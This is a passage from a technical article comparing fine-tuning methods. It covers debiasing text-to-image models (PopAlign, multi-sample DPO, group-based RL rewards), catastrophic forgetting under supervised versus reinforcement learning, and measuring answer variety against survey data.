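Li and colleagues trained for 750 steps with eight pictures per step, or about 6,000 pictures in all. They then wrote 100 new neutral prompts and generated 100 pictures for each. To score the results they used the fairness discrepancy, a measure from earlier work on fair image generation:

$$f=\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ideal}}[p(u|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(u|x)]\,\Big\|_2 .$$

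Here $u$ is an attribute such as gender, and $p(u|x)$ is the vector of probabilities that a classifier assigns to the categories of $u$ for picture $x$. The measure is the Euclidean distance between the average of these vectors over the model's pictures and the vector of ideal shares. For two genders with equal ideal shares, it equals $\sqrt2\,|m-\tfrac12|$, where $m$ is the share of women, so it ranges from 0 to about 0.71.

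| | SDXL | After SFT | After PopAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender discrepancy | 0.417 | 0.307 | 0.184 |
| Race discrepancy | 0.666 | 0.471 | 0.258 |
| CLIP score, neutral prompts | 28.2 | 21.3 | 28.2 |
| HPS score, neutral prompts | 25.2 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| Aesthetic score, neutral prompts | 5.66 | 5.72 | 5.84 |
| Gender recall, identity-specific prompts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Race recall, identity-specific prompts | 99.8 | 95.1 | 98.8 |
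| CLIP score, ordinary users' prompts | 32.8 | 31.6 | 32.3 |

The gender figures correspond to a majority of 79 per cent before training, 72 per cent after SFT and 63 per cent after PopAlign. If one racial group dominates and the other five share the rest equally, the dominant group's share would fall from 77 per cent before training to 60 per cent with SFT and 40 per cent with PopAlign. These conversions treat all the pictures as one pool, so a prompt that skews female can offset one that skews male.

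### Supervised fine-tuning improved balance and damaged the pictures

SFT kept the under-represented groups here and reduced both discrepancies by more than a quarter, as expected from training on balanced pictures. PopAlign reduced them by more than half. With only 6,000 training pictures, the comparison shows how far each method gets in a short run and doesn't establish what longer training would produce.

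SFT reduced image quality and prompt-following. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, fell by almost seven points on neutral prompts. The HPS score, which comes from a model trained on human choices between pictures, also fell, although the aesthetic score rose slightly. When a prompt named a race, the classifier found that race in 95.1 per cent of the SFT model's pictures, down from 99.8 per cent. PopAlign lost one point on this test and one point on the same test for gender, on which SFT lost nothing.

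Many of the ordinary users' prompts, taken from the public Pick-a-Pic collection, are unrelated to the training data, and some contain no people. This makes them the closest counterpart in this experiment to the middle peak of the three-peak model. Their CLIP scores fell by 1.2 points under SFT and 0.5 under PopAlign, which is mild compared with the disappearance of the middle peak.

The pattern is similar in a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned it on a dataset of faces. The combined fairness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.52 to 0.62, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.34 and the CLIP score also dropped. The dataset mixed real and synthetic portraits, so some of the loss could come from the photographs rather than from SFT itself. SFT scored higher on fairness than the two editing and guidance methods tested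 on the same model.

The quality scores are also biased. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from pictures of people of various races and adjusted the models' input noise to raise a chosen score, using prompts that didn't mention race. According to their classifier, raising HPS turned 89 per cent of the non-white people white, and raising CLIP turned 36 per cent white. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) looks for the origin of such biases in the human preference data that developers use to train scoring models. But this bias can't easily explain SFT's low scores. A scorer that favours white faces should penalise PopAlign more than SFT, since PopAlign's pictures were the most racially balanced, yet PopAlign's CLIP score didn't fall.

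### The penalty, the centring term and human judges

Li and colleagues compared divergence penalties of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. A higher penalty gave better pictures and a larger discrepancy, and they chose 5,000. These numbers probably refer to $\beta'$, which would explain why they are so much larger than the 0.5 used in the three-peak experiment. With sets of ten pictures and 1,000 denoising steps, for instance, a $\beta'$ of 5,000 would correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.25.

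They also moved the centring term $\mu$. With $\mu$ closer to the losers' average ($\alpha = 0.25$), training diverged and the CLIP score fell to 16.3. With $\mu$ closer to the winners' average ($\alpha = 0.75$), the discrepancies improved to 0.170 for gender and 0.222 for race, but CLIP fell to 26.4 and HPS to 23.7. This fits the calculation for the three peaks, in which the same setting made the loss behave partly like SFT.

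Li and colleagues also compared the models without classifiers by showing crowd workers two sets of five pictures, one from SDXL and one from PopAlign. Three workers judged each pair and could call it a tie. They generally found PopAlign's sets more diverse and fair, and the quality about equal. They had also been told to consider colour and subject matter, so some votes for "fair" may have reflected visual variety. The workers didn't see any SFT pictures, so the evidence for SFT's loss of quality comes from automatic scores and a few printed examples.

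### Multi-sample DPO and IPO

Wang and colleagues developed the same idea independently, in two versions. Their multi-sample DPO keeps the sets together inside the loss and uses the average of $h$ over each set, so larger sets don't produce larger updates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\bar h_w-\beta\,\bar h_l\big).$$

Their other version extends identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed margin:

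$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mIPO}}=\Big(\bar h_w-\bar h_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 .$$

The number $\tau$ sets the margin. Averages over a few pictures are noisy, and squaring them inflates the expected loss by exactly the variance of that noise. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the variance, which makes the loss unbiased even for small sets. The sigmoid has no such simple correction.

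When every losing set leans the same way, the DPO loss can push the model the other way without limit. A fixed margin stops this push, but not necessarily at an even split. If the winning sets are half women and the losing sets have the model's original share $s$ of women, then $\bar h_w-\bar h_l$ equals $(\tfrac12-s)$ times the change in the log-odds of drawing a woman. For doctors, with $s$ at 6 per cent, a margin of 1.21 gives an even split. For an occupation that starts at 30 per cent women, the same margin would give more than 99 per cent women. If training ran to the end, a single margin $\tau$ could therefore not balance prompts with different starting biases.

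Wang and colleagues tested the DPO version on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, using 40 occupations for training and 10 for testing. Each winning set had six pictures, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the losing sets came from the unmodified model. They measured the results with Simpson's index, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, the chance that two random pictures fall into different categories. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

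| | Original | SFT | DPO on single pictures | Multi-sample DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 |

SFT did better here than ordinary DPO. If every occupation had the same split, the gender row would correspond to a minority share of 6 per cent at first, 20 per cent after SFT, 17 per cent after DPO and 23 per cent after multi-sample DPO. Wang and colleagues don't report picture quality for this test, so we can't tell whether SFT lowered it as it did in SDXL.

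The table includes ordinary DPO, which compares single pictures, trained on the same balanced winners and biased losers. The PopAlign experiment lacks this comparison. Single-picture DPO achieved most of the improvement, presumably because the counts of winners and losers already contain the information about balance. Comparing whole sets helped further, but less than the choice of training pictures did.

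The advantage of comparing sets of outputs was clearer in text. When Wang and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3 8B to pick random whole numbers, multi-sample IPO gave a more even spread than ordinary IPO in 95 per cent of comparisons, and multi-sample DPO beat ordinary DPO in 80 per cent.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Later work has moved toward reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new pictures during training and learns from their scores. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model produces a group of pictures for one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Using GRPO to improve balance therefore requires a way to score each picture for a property of the whole group.

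Chen, Zhou and colleagues count categories. If $N_k$ of the $N$ pictures in a group show category $k$, each of them gets a reward based on

$$\log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}.$$

If 6 of 100 generated doctors are women, each woman receives a reward of $\log(94/6)$, or about 2.75, and each man receives a penalty of the same size. A classifier can supply this number because it counts the women and men in the whole group. The reward falls to zero when the group is balanced. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method raised the combined fairness score from 0.52 to 0.68, while the CLIP score rose slightly and the aesthetic score fell slightly.

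Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a reward for coverage instead. They score each picture on every category, take the best score for each category in a set of $k$ pictures, and add up these best scores. If every picture belongs clearly to one category, and category $d$ has share $q_d$, the expected total is

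$$\sum_d\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big].$$

With $k=1$ this always equals 1, so the reward does not favour any split. With two categories and $k=2$ it becomes $1+2m(1-m)$, which is 1.11 when women are 6 per cent. It is highest, at 1.5, for an even split, because a second picture in a category the set already covers adds little.

They tested the method on 200 occupations that it hadn't seen in training, with 16 pictures each and five race categories. Their fairness score is 1 when the categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears. CLIP provided the training reward, and the two other classifiers played no part in training:

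| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Pictures scored singly | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| Category counts | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Coverage of the set | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

Scoring pictures one at a time barely changed the balance, as the formula predicts. The coverage reward did not substantially lower quality scores. The gains were smaller on another model, FLUX.1-dev.

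The pooled scores overstate the balance a user would see for one prompt. All five race categories appeared in only 19 per cent of the 16-picture batches, up from 9 per cent originally. With a perfectly even generator, the figure would be 86 per cent. Some categories probably remain rare, and prompts that skew in different directions can also offset one another when their results are pooled.

Onoda and colleagues point out that this kind of training can only reward categories the model already produces. This is a serious limit for a prompt like "engineer", for which SDXL produced no women in a hundred attempts. PopAlign avoids the problem by using a different prompt to get its images of women engineers.

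### Reaching a target without retraining

A user who can't retrain a model can generate extra pictures and keep a balanced selection. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that provably needs close to the fewest possible requests when the model's share of each category is unknown. The basic algorithm draws a list of categories from the target distribution, then queries the model until it can fill the list. Pictures within each category keep their original variety. The number of requests depends on the rarest category. Getting five women and five men would take about 83 pictures of doctors from SDXL on average, and about 1,000 pictures of engineers if women were 0.5 per cent of them.

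Guidance changes the pictures while the model is making them. In *Debias Anything*, d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) assign each unfinished picture in a batch to a category so that the batch meets the target, choosing the assignment that fits the pictures best. They then nudge each picture toward its category at every step. In one example, this turned three of six portraits of women into portraits of men, but it also removed variety in pose, leaving all six faces centred and looking straight ahead. Adding a term that pushes pictures back toward rarer kinds of output restored some of that variety.

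The results can look less impressive when people count them than when software does. *EquiSteer* (2026), which also steers the model during generation, had two people label samples of 50 pictures per condition. On SDXL, the white share fell from 68 to 16 per cent and the Black share rose from 3 to 32 per cent, against a target of 20 per cent each. The share of women fell from 42 to 39 per cent, slightly further from the target of 50 per cent, but with samples this small the change in gender could easily be chance.

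### Who chooses the target, and what counts as balanced

Li and colleagues chose equal shares for two genders and six races, though no country's population is split equally among those six races. They acknowledge that people may disagree about prompts such as "the president of the United States", and left such prompts out. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose equal shares, regional or global statistics, or a custom distribution. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions for each group in the chosen proportions, much as Li and colleagues did when they built their winning sets.

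In ordinary preference training, the choice of target is less visible because it depends on who labelled the data. In *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 25 people compared two pictures, and 18 preferred the same one. The paper's method gives less weight to comparisons that look like minority judgements, whether they reflect mistakes or real differences in taste. This can make training more stable, but it treats the other seven people's taste as a problem to suppress.

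Another limitation is that PopAlign's classifier recognises only "male" and "female", so a model could have a gender discrepancy of zero and never draw a visibly non-binary person. Li and colleagues suggested that human judges could build the winning sets by swapping one picture at a time and keeping each swap that makes the set fairer, but considered this too expensive to try.

The race categories in the training prompts are the ones their classifier recognises, and the evaluation also relies on gender and race classifiers. If the same classifier mistakes one group for another in both training and evaluation, the error can pass the filter and then count as a success. Classifiers also differ widely in accuracy. *BiasIG* (2026) compared several with human labels on 1,000 generated pictures. CLIP was right about sex 87 per cent of the time and about race 71 per cent, while a model fine-tuned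 for the task reached 100 and 99 per cent.

A classifier that is equally likely to misclassify men and women makes an unbalanced model look more balanced than it is. If the probability of error is $e$, the measured distance from an even split is $(1-2e)$ times the true distance. At CLIP's error rate, this hides about a quarter of the imbalance. Blurred or ambiguous faces also lower the fairness discrepancy, because a face that the classifier gives a 50 per cent chance of being a woman's counts as perfectly balanced. A method that damages the pictures could therefore look fairer partly because the classifier can't identify the gender of some faces.

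## Learning a new task: what happens to the old one

In the image experiments, developers wanted to bring back a mode that had become rare. More often, developers fine-tune a model to teach it something new and want the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during this process catastrophic forgetting.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study forgetting in a model with two modes, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. If $w$ is the old mode's share, the model's distribution is

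$$q_w(y) = w\,p_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}(y).$$

The setup makes the old task as easy as possible to remember, because the model already represents both modes correctly and training can change only $w$. Even so, SFT on new-task data alone provably drives $w$ to zero.

The reason is simplest when the modes don't overlap. Any probability left on the old mode is then unavailable to the new examples, so the loss, apart from a constant, is $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$, as it was for the recipe assistant that stopped suggesting desserts. It is 0.69 when half of the outputs are old, 0.11 when a tenth are and 0 when none are.

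If the modes overlap, some new examples could also have come from the old mode, which gives training a reason to keep it. Let $r_{\text{old}}(y) = w\,p_{\text{old}}(y)/q_w(y)$ be the probability that output $y$ came from the old mode. With $w$ expressed through a logit, as in the three-peak calculation, gradient descent pushes that logit by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[r_{\text{old}}(y)\big] - w.$$

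The first term is the leakage, the average probability with which the model attributes new examples to the old mode. For two bell-shaped peaks of equal width, with centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that

$$\text{leakage} \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8}.$$

With an old share of 0.5 and a separation of 6, the leakage is at most about 0.006, against a downward push of 0.5.

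Peaks that lie closer together overlap more, but never enough to save the old mode. Let $X = p_{\text{old}}(y)/p_{\text{new}}(y)$. Over the new data, $X$ averages 1, and the loss is the average of $-\log(1-w+wX)$. Since $-\log$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss is at least $-\log 1 = 0$, with equality only at $w=0$. This holds for any two distinct distributions, whether or not they are bell-shaped.

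As with the middle peak, the decline slows as the old mode's share shrinks, so some of that mode remains if training stops early.

### Replay sets the old share

Replay changes where training ends. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the old mode, the model matches the data exactly when $w=\lambda$, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that this is the only optimum.

With replay, full training brings the old mode's share to its share of the new data, rather than preserving its original share. Suppose the recipe assistant used to suggest desserts 30 per cent of the time, and the restaurant adds enough dessert cards to make up 5 per cent of the new data. After full training, the assistant suggests desserts 5 per cent of the time. To keep the original 30 per cent, dessert cards would need to make up 30 per cent of the data.

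The old examples must also be in the data that the loss averages over. The restaurant could instead keep a copy of the original dessert mode, use it for a fixed 5 per cent of answers, and train the rest of the system on savoury cards only. Desserts would never fall below 5 per cent of all answers, but the trained part would still stop producing them completely.

### Reverse KL keeps the old mode if the target contains it

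Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan contrast SFT with reinforcement learning, which they model as minimising reverse KL to a target distribution. A fraction $\alpha$ of this target is old behaviour, and they prove that the best model has $w=\alpha$, so the old mode survives.

However, the two results differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL divergence. The SFT target contains only new behaviour, while the reinforcement learning target contains both old and new behaviour. Liang, Jin and colleagues, including Balasubramanian, point this out in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026). Swapping the targets reverses the outcome. Forward KL toward the mixture also gives $w=\alpha$, since it is equivalent to replay with $\lambda=\alpha$. If the modes don't overlap, reverse KL toward the new mode alone is infinite for any positive $w$, so its optimum has no old mode either.

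In practice, reinforcement learning targets the exact solution $\pi^*$ given earlier. How much old behaviour this target contains depends on the reference model, the reward and the weight β on the divergence penalty. Suppose the reference model gives each mode half of its outputs, and old outputs earn one point less than new ones. The old mode's share of the target is then 27 per cent at β = 1 and about 0.005 per cent at β = 0.1. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan construct a reward that makes the target equal to the desired mixture, but this requires knowing the mixture in advance, as does the bonus for pictures of women doctors described earlier.

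They also analyse TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. Its objective gives extra weight to high-reward outputs and penalises moving away from the reference model. When the old and new modes overlap and the new one earns more reward, the optimal share of the old mode is exactly zero unless the penalty exceeds a threshold.

An old mode can also become distorted while keeping its share of the outputs. A recipe assistant might still suggest desserts as often as before, but make them too salty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that when a model is trained with reverse KL toward the mixture, the gradient on an already correct old mode shrinks at the rate $e^{-\delta^2/8}$ as the distance $\delta$ between the modes grows.

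These results describe averages over infinitely many samples, but real training uses small batches. If the old mode's share is 0.02 and each batch contains 64 of the model's own outputs, the chance that a batch contains no output from the old mode is $0.98^{64}$, or about 27 per cent. An update from such a batch contains no direct information about the old mode.

Replay helps here in a different way than it does in SFT. If old examples replace 5 per cent of the model's own outputs, only about 1 per cent of batches contain no old output. Developers can then reweight the outputs to keep the average update the same as without replay. No output needs a weight above $1/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of outputs replaced, and this limits the noise.

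### A model with one peak and a model with two

The two-mode model comes from a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*. Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning seemed to forget less than SFT. Reverse KL is usually described as mode-seeking, so one would expect reinforcement learning to abandon old modes more readily.

Their target had an old peak at −3 with 75 per cent of the probability and a new peak at 3.5 with 25 per cent. They measured how much of each target peak the model covered, and trained until coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9. In the first test, the model had a single peak that started near the old one and had to move or stretch to reach the new one. Both methods caused heavy forgetting, with coverage of the old peak falling by 0.64 for forward KL and 0.70 for reverse KL.

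In the second test, the model started with two peaks, one roughly covering the old target peak and the other at 0.5, some distance from the new target. Forward KL moved probability out of the old peak, reducing its coverage by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the old peak mostly intact. Chen and colleagues consider this case closer to a real language model, which has many modes before fine-tuning.

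This advantage has limits, because reverse KL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues moved the model's second peak further from its target, to distances of 4 to 6. Forward KL forgot badly at a high learning rate (the size of each training step) and failed to reach the new peak at a low one.

It is also unclear whether the two tests used the same target for reverse KL. The main text describes training "with respect to" the new peak, while the appendix gives the whole mixture as the target. If the target was the whole mixture, a single-peak model that starts on the old peak would stay there, because most of the target's probability is already there. If the target was the new peak alone, reverse KL would put a very large penalty on the two-peak model's old outputs. Some of the difference between the tests may therefore be due to the target rather than the number of peaks.

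### Experiments with Llama and Qwen

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5. They trained each model on one of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and Countdown asks for an equation that reaches a given number. After training, they tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics problems and two safety tests.

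They compared three ways of training:

- SFT on correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.
- Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers that the model itself produced before fine-tuning.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

The table shows results for the larger model of each family, in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "loss" is the average decline on the other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO.

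| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
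| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved performance on IFEval more than GRPO did, but it caused more forgetting on every task. It also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the original Llama 8B won 41.6 per cent of comparisons. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0 per cent after GRPO on the same task.

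Training on the model's own earlier answers did not prevent losses on other tasks. In the smaller Llama model, Self-SFT on MMLU lowered performance on the other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points for SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 points for GRPO.

### Ruling out other explanations

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues tested the differences one at a time. They began with the divergence penalty, an obvious feature that could keep a model close to its old behaviour. Removing the penalty (setting β to 0 instead of 0.05) made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

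The next factor was how GRPO weights answers, which it does by comparing each one with the others in its group. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't make this comparison, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but in most cases they forgot just as little.

The remaining explanation was on-policy data, meaning answers the model produces as it currently stands. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept SFT but had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the training prompts. This matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting. So training doesn't need fresh answers at every step, but answers from before fine-tuning are too old.

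Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found, independently, that reinforcement learning kept more of the old abilities than supervised fine-tuning did at the same level of new skill. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. They used no divergence penalty, and tried dozens of training settings for each method to compare the best trade-offs between new skill and old abilities.

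They explain this by how far training moves the model from its starting distribution. Many distributions can solve a task perfectly, and some are closer to the starting model than others. In one experiment, they trained a small network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network initially answers "4" 60 per cent of the time, "8" 18 per cent, "0" 2 per cent and "9" 20 per cent. The closest distribution with only correct answers removes "9" and scales up the rest, to 75, 22.5 and 2.5 per cent. Its reverse KL divergence from the starting distribution is 0.22. A teacher that labels every even digit "0" is also always correct, but copying it gives a divergence of 3.9.

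Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the original model. SFT instead moves the model towards the distribution its labels come from, which may be further away. When they trained SFT on labels drawn from the closest correct distribution, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning did.

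In this example, the rare answer "0" keeps its proportion to the other correct answers. But the proof relies on exact projections onto the set of correct distributions, so plain gradient ascent does not necessarily preserve that proportion. Sinha and colleagues showed that the more common of two equally good outcomes can become even more common relative to the other during training.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

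A curve based on the KL divergence between the starting and trained models explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this divergence only on prompts from the new task, so a developer could use it to estimate forgetting without knowing which old abilities were at risk.

Later results fit this relationship less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the divergence and the loss of old abilities. Self-SFT on MMLU changed the smaller Llama model less than SFT did but caused more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its prior ability than the SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence.

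*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) gives a similar example using another measure of distance. Two models moved almost the same distance (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the one trained by SFT retained 83 per cent of its earlier performance, while the one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs retained 95 per cent. Distance matters, but it does not fully determine what a model loses.

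### The learning rate may matter more

More recent experiments suggest that on-policy data may not be the main cause. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) again trained Llama 8B on MMLU, the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain, and the model lost essentially none of its other abilities.

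Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT and found that the model forgot less but didn't learn the task as well. The smaller batches may explain the different result, because they allow more steps for the same number of passes through the data, so the model can learn the task gradually.

A developer who compares SFT settings only on the new task could easily choose one that damages earlier abilities. On a tool-use task, Joshi and colleagues found two settings whose scores differed by about 1 point, but the lower-scoring one kept 9 points more on tests of earlier abilities. The damage was not visible in the training loss or the size of the parameter changes, so developers have to test the old abilities directly.

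Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can see a correct example provides the training signal. For each method they chose the settings with the best sum of new gain and old retention:

| Task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
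| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. On-policy training kept an advantage on the bar exam and tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it could still cause severe forgetting when the rate was too high.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated the factors more directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small models to imitate larger ones and independently varied which model wrote the training answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the answers made much less difference. In a closer comparison on Countdown, answers from the larger model usually caused slightly less forgetting than the small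 model's own.

This experiment used imitation without rewards, so it doesn't rule out an advantage specific to reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues had searched over many settings and still found that SFT caused more forgetting. But training on someone else's answers doesn't inevitably cause the large losses shown in the table for Llama and Qwen.

Some training examples may cause more forgetting than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to words or word fragments in the training text that differ from what the model confidently predicts. Leaving these out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting. They are rare in the model's own answers, which could be one reason why on-policy data often helps.

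### From test scores to minority outputs

Forgetting a task differs from losing a minority output. In the theorem, the old and new modes compete for probability on the same prompt, so any gain for the new mode is a loss for the old one. In the language-model experiments, the old abilities involve different prompts. Training on Countdown can lower the probability of a good answer to a history question only indirectly, through parameters that both tasks share. This is why Joshi and colleagues could find settings with equal gains on the new task but very different losses on the old ones, which would be impossible in a two-mode model where only $w$ can change.

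Test scores are also a poor measure of variety. If someone asks for a prime number below 10, a model that answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often and a model that only answers 7 are both always right. If fine-tuning turned the first model into the second, an accuracy test would record no forgetting. The near-zero losses for GRPO therefore don't show that it preserves rare answers, and reinforcement learning can reduce variety even while accuracy rises.

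Two theoretical studies address minority outputs more directly. Liang and colleagues study answers that differ only in style, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". If the model initially uses the styles equally often, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness keeps them equally common, while SFT copies the teacher's preferred style. In their simplified model, this change in style can cause wrong answers on an earlier task, even though every training example is correct. The errors disappear if training continues long enough with small steps.

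In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthens every problem-solving strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those that appear in the demonstrations. SFT therefore loses valid strategies that are absent from the demonstrations. The effect was weaker in practice when the demonstrations came from a related model. A Qwen model trained on another Qwen model's answers beat the reinforcement learning models on one test outside its training data.

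None of this evidence automatically applies to DPO, which usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that the DPO loss doesn't depend on how the answers were produced, so they can come from a different model. If on-policy data is what prevents forgetting, DPO on a fixed dataset should cause about as much forgetting as SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a close relative of DPO that also learns from winning and losing answers but has no reference model. A model trained with SimPO on a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers to science questions forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. So training against losing answers wasn't enough to protect the old abilities, though DPO might have done somewhat better because it uses a reference model. Models trained with reinforcement learning that used only correct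 answers forgot as little as those trained with GRPO.

This is consistent with the three-peak experiment, where the middle peak survived because winners and losers cancelled out, not because the data was on-policy. In a language model, shared parameters make that cancellation inexact.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment that used DPO on a fixed dataset and counted how many modes a model covered. A model that started with many modes could shift probability toward the preferred one without losing the others, but a model that had already lost modes could not easily recover them from the fixed pairs. For larger language models, Joshi and colleagues list DPO among the methods that still need to be compared using settings chosen for both learning and retention.

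## Survey answers: supervised fine-tuning on a representative sample

Opinion surveys can show whether a model still gives its rarer answers, which a test score can't. When thousands of people have answered the same question, a developer knows what share chose each option and can compare the model's probabilities with those shares. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) made this comparison before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and found that SFT on enough human answers corrects both too little variety and too much. This is the strongest evidence so far that SFT need not remove minority answers, although their main measure of variety detects rare answers poorly.

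### Collision probability

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. This is 1 minus the Simpson's index that Wang and colleagues used for pictures. With $\pi(a)$ for the share of option $a$, it is

$$C(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2.$$

$C$ is 0.5 for an even split between two options, 0.58 for a 70/30 split and 1 when everyone agrees. Its inverse, $1/C$, is the effective number of options, about 1.7 for a 70/30 split.

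The collision ratio compares a model $q$ with a target population $p$:

$$R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. If people split 70/30 and the model splits 90/10, the ratio is 0.82/0.58, or 1.41.

### Fine-tuning can err in either direction

Suppose a developer repeats the same fine-tuning many times, each time with a fresh sample of the same size. The resulting models differ. Let $\bar q$ be their average distribution and $b=\bar q-p$ its bias, the amount by which it misses the target on each option. The average of a squared number is the square of its average plus its variance, so

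$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_a \mathrm{Var}\,q(a)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_a b(a)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\textstyle\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)}_{\text{alignment}}\Big].$$

Variance and squared bias can only raise the ratio. The alignment term is positive when the model gives too much probability to common answers and negative when it gives too much to rare ones.

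With a 70/30 target, an average model of 90/10 has a squared bias of 0.08 and an alignment of +0.16, so the ratio is 1.41. An average model of 50/50 has the same squared bias but an alignment of −0.16, so the ratio is 0.86. Variance can push the expected ratio above 1 even without bias. If half of the training runs end at 90/10 and half at 50/50, the average matches the target exactly, but the expected ratio is 1.14.

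### Small samples lose rare answers

A small sample can miss a rare answer. If 2 per cent of people give an answer, the chance that none of 100 random respondents gives it is about 0.13. When this happens, SFT pushes the answer's probability toward zero.

The answer's average share across samples is still 2 per cent, because samples with too many copies offset those with none. The chance of four or more copies, at least double the right number, is about 0.14. But a developer usually trains on one sample, and everything the model generates reflects that sample's errors.

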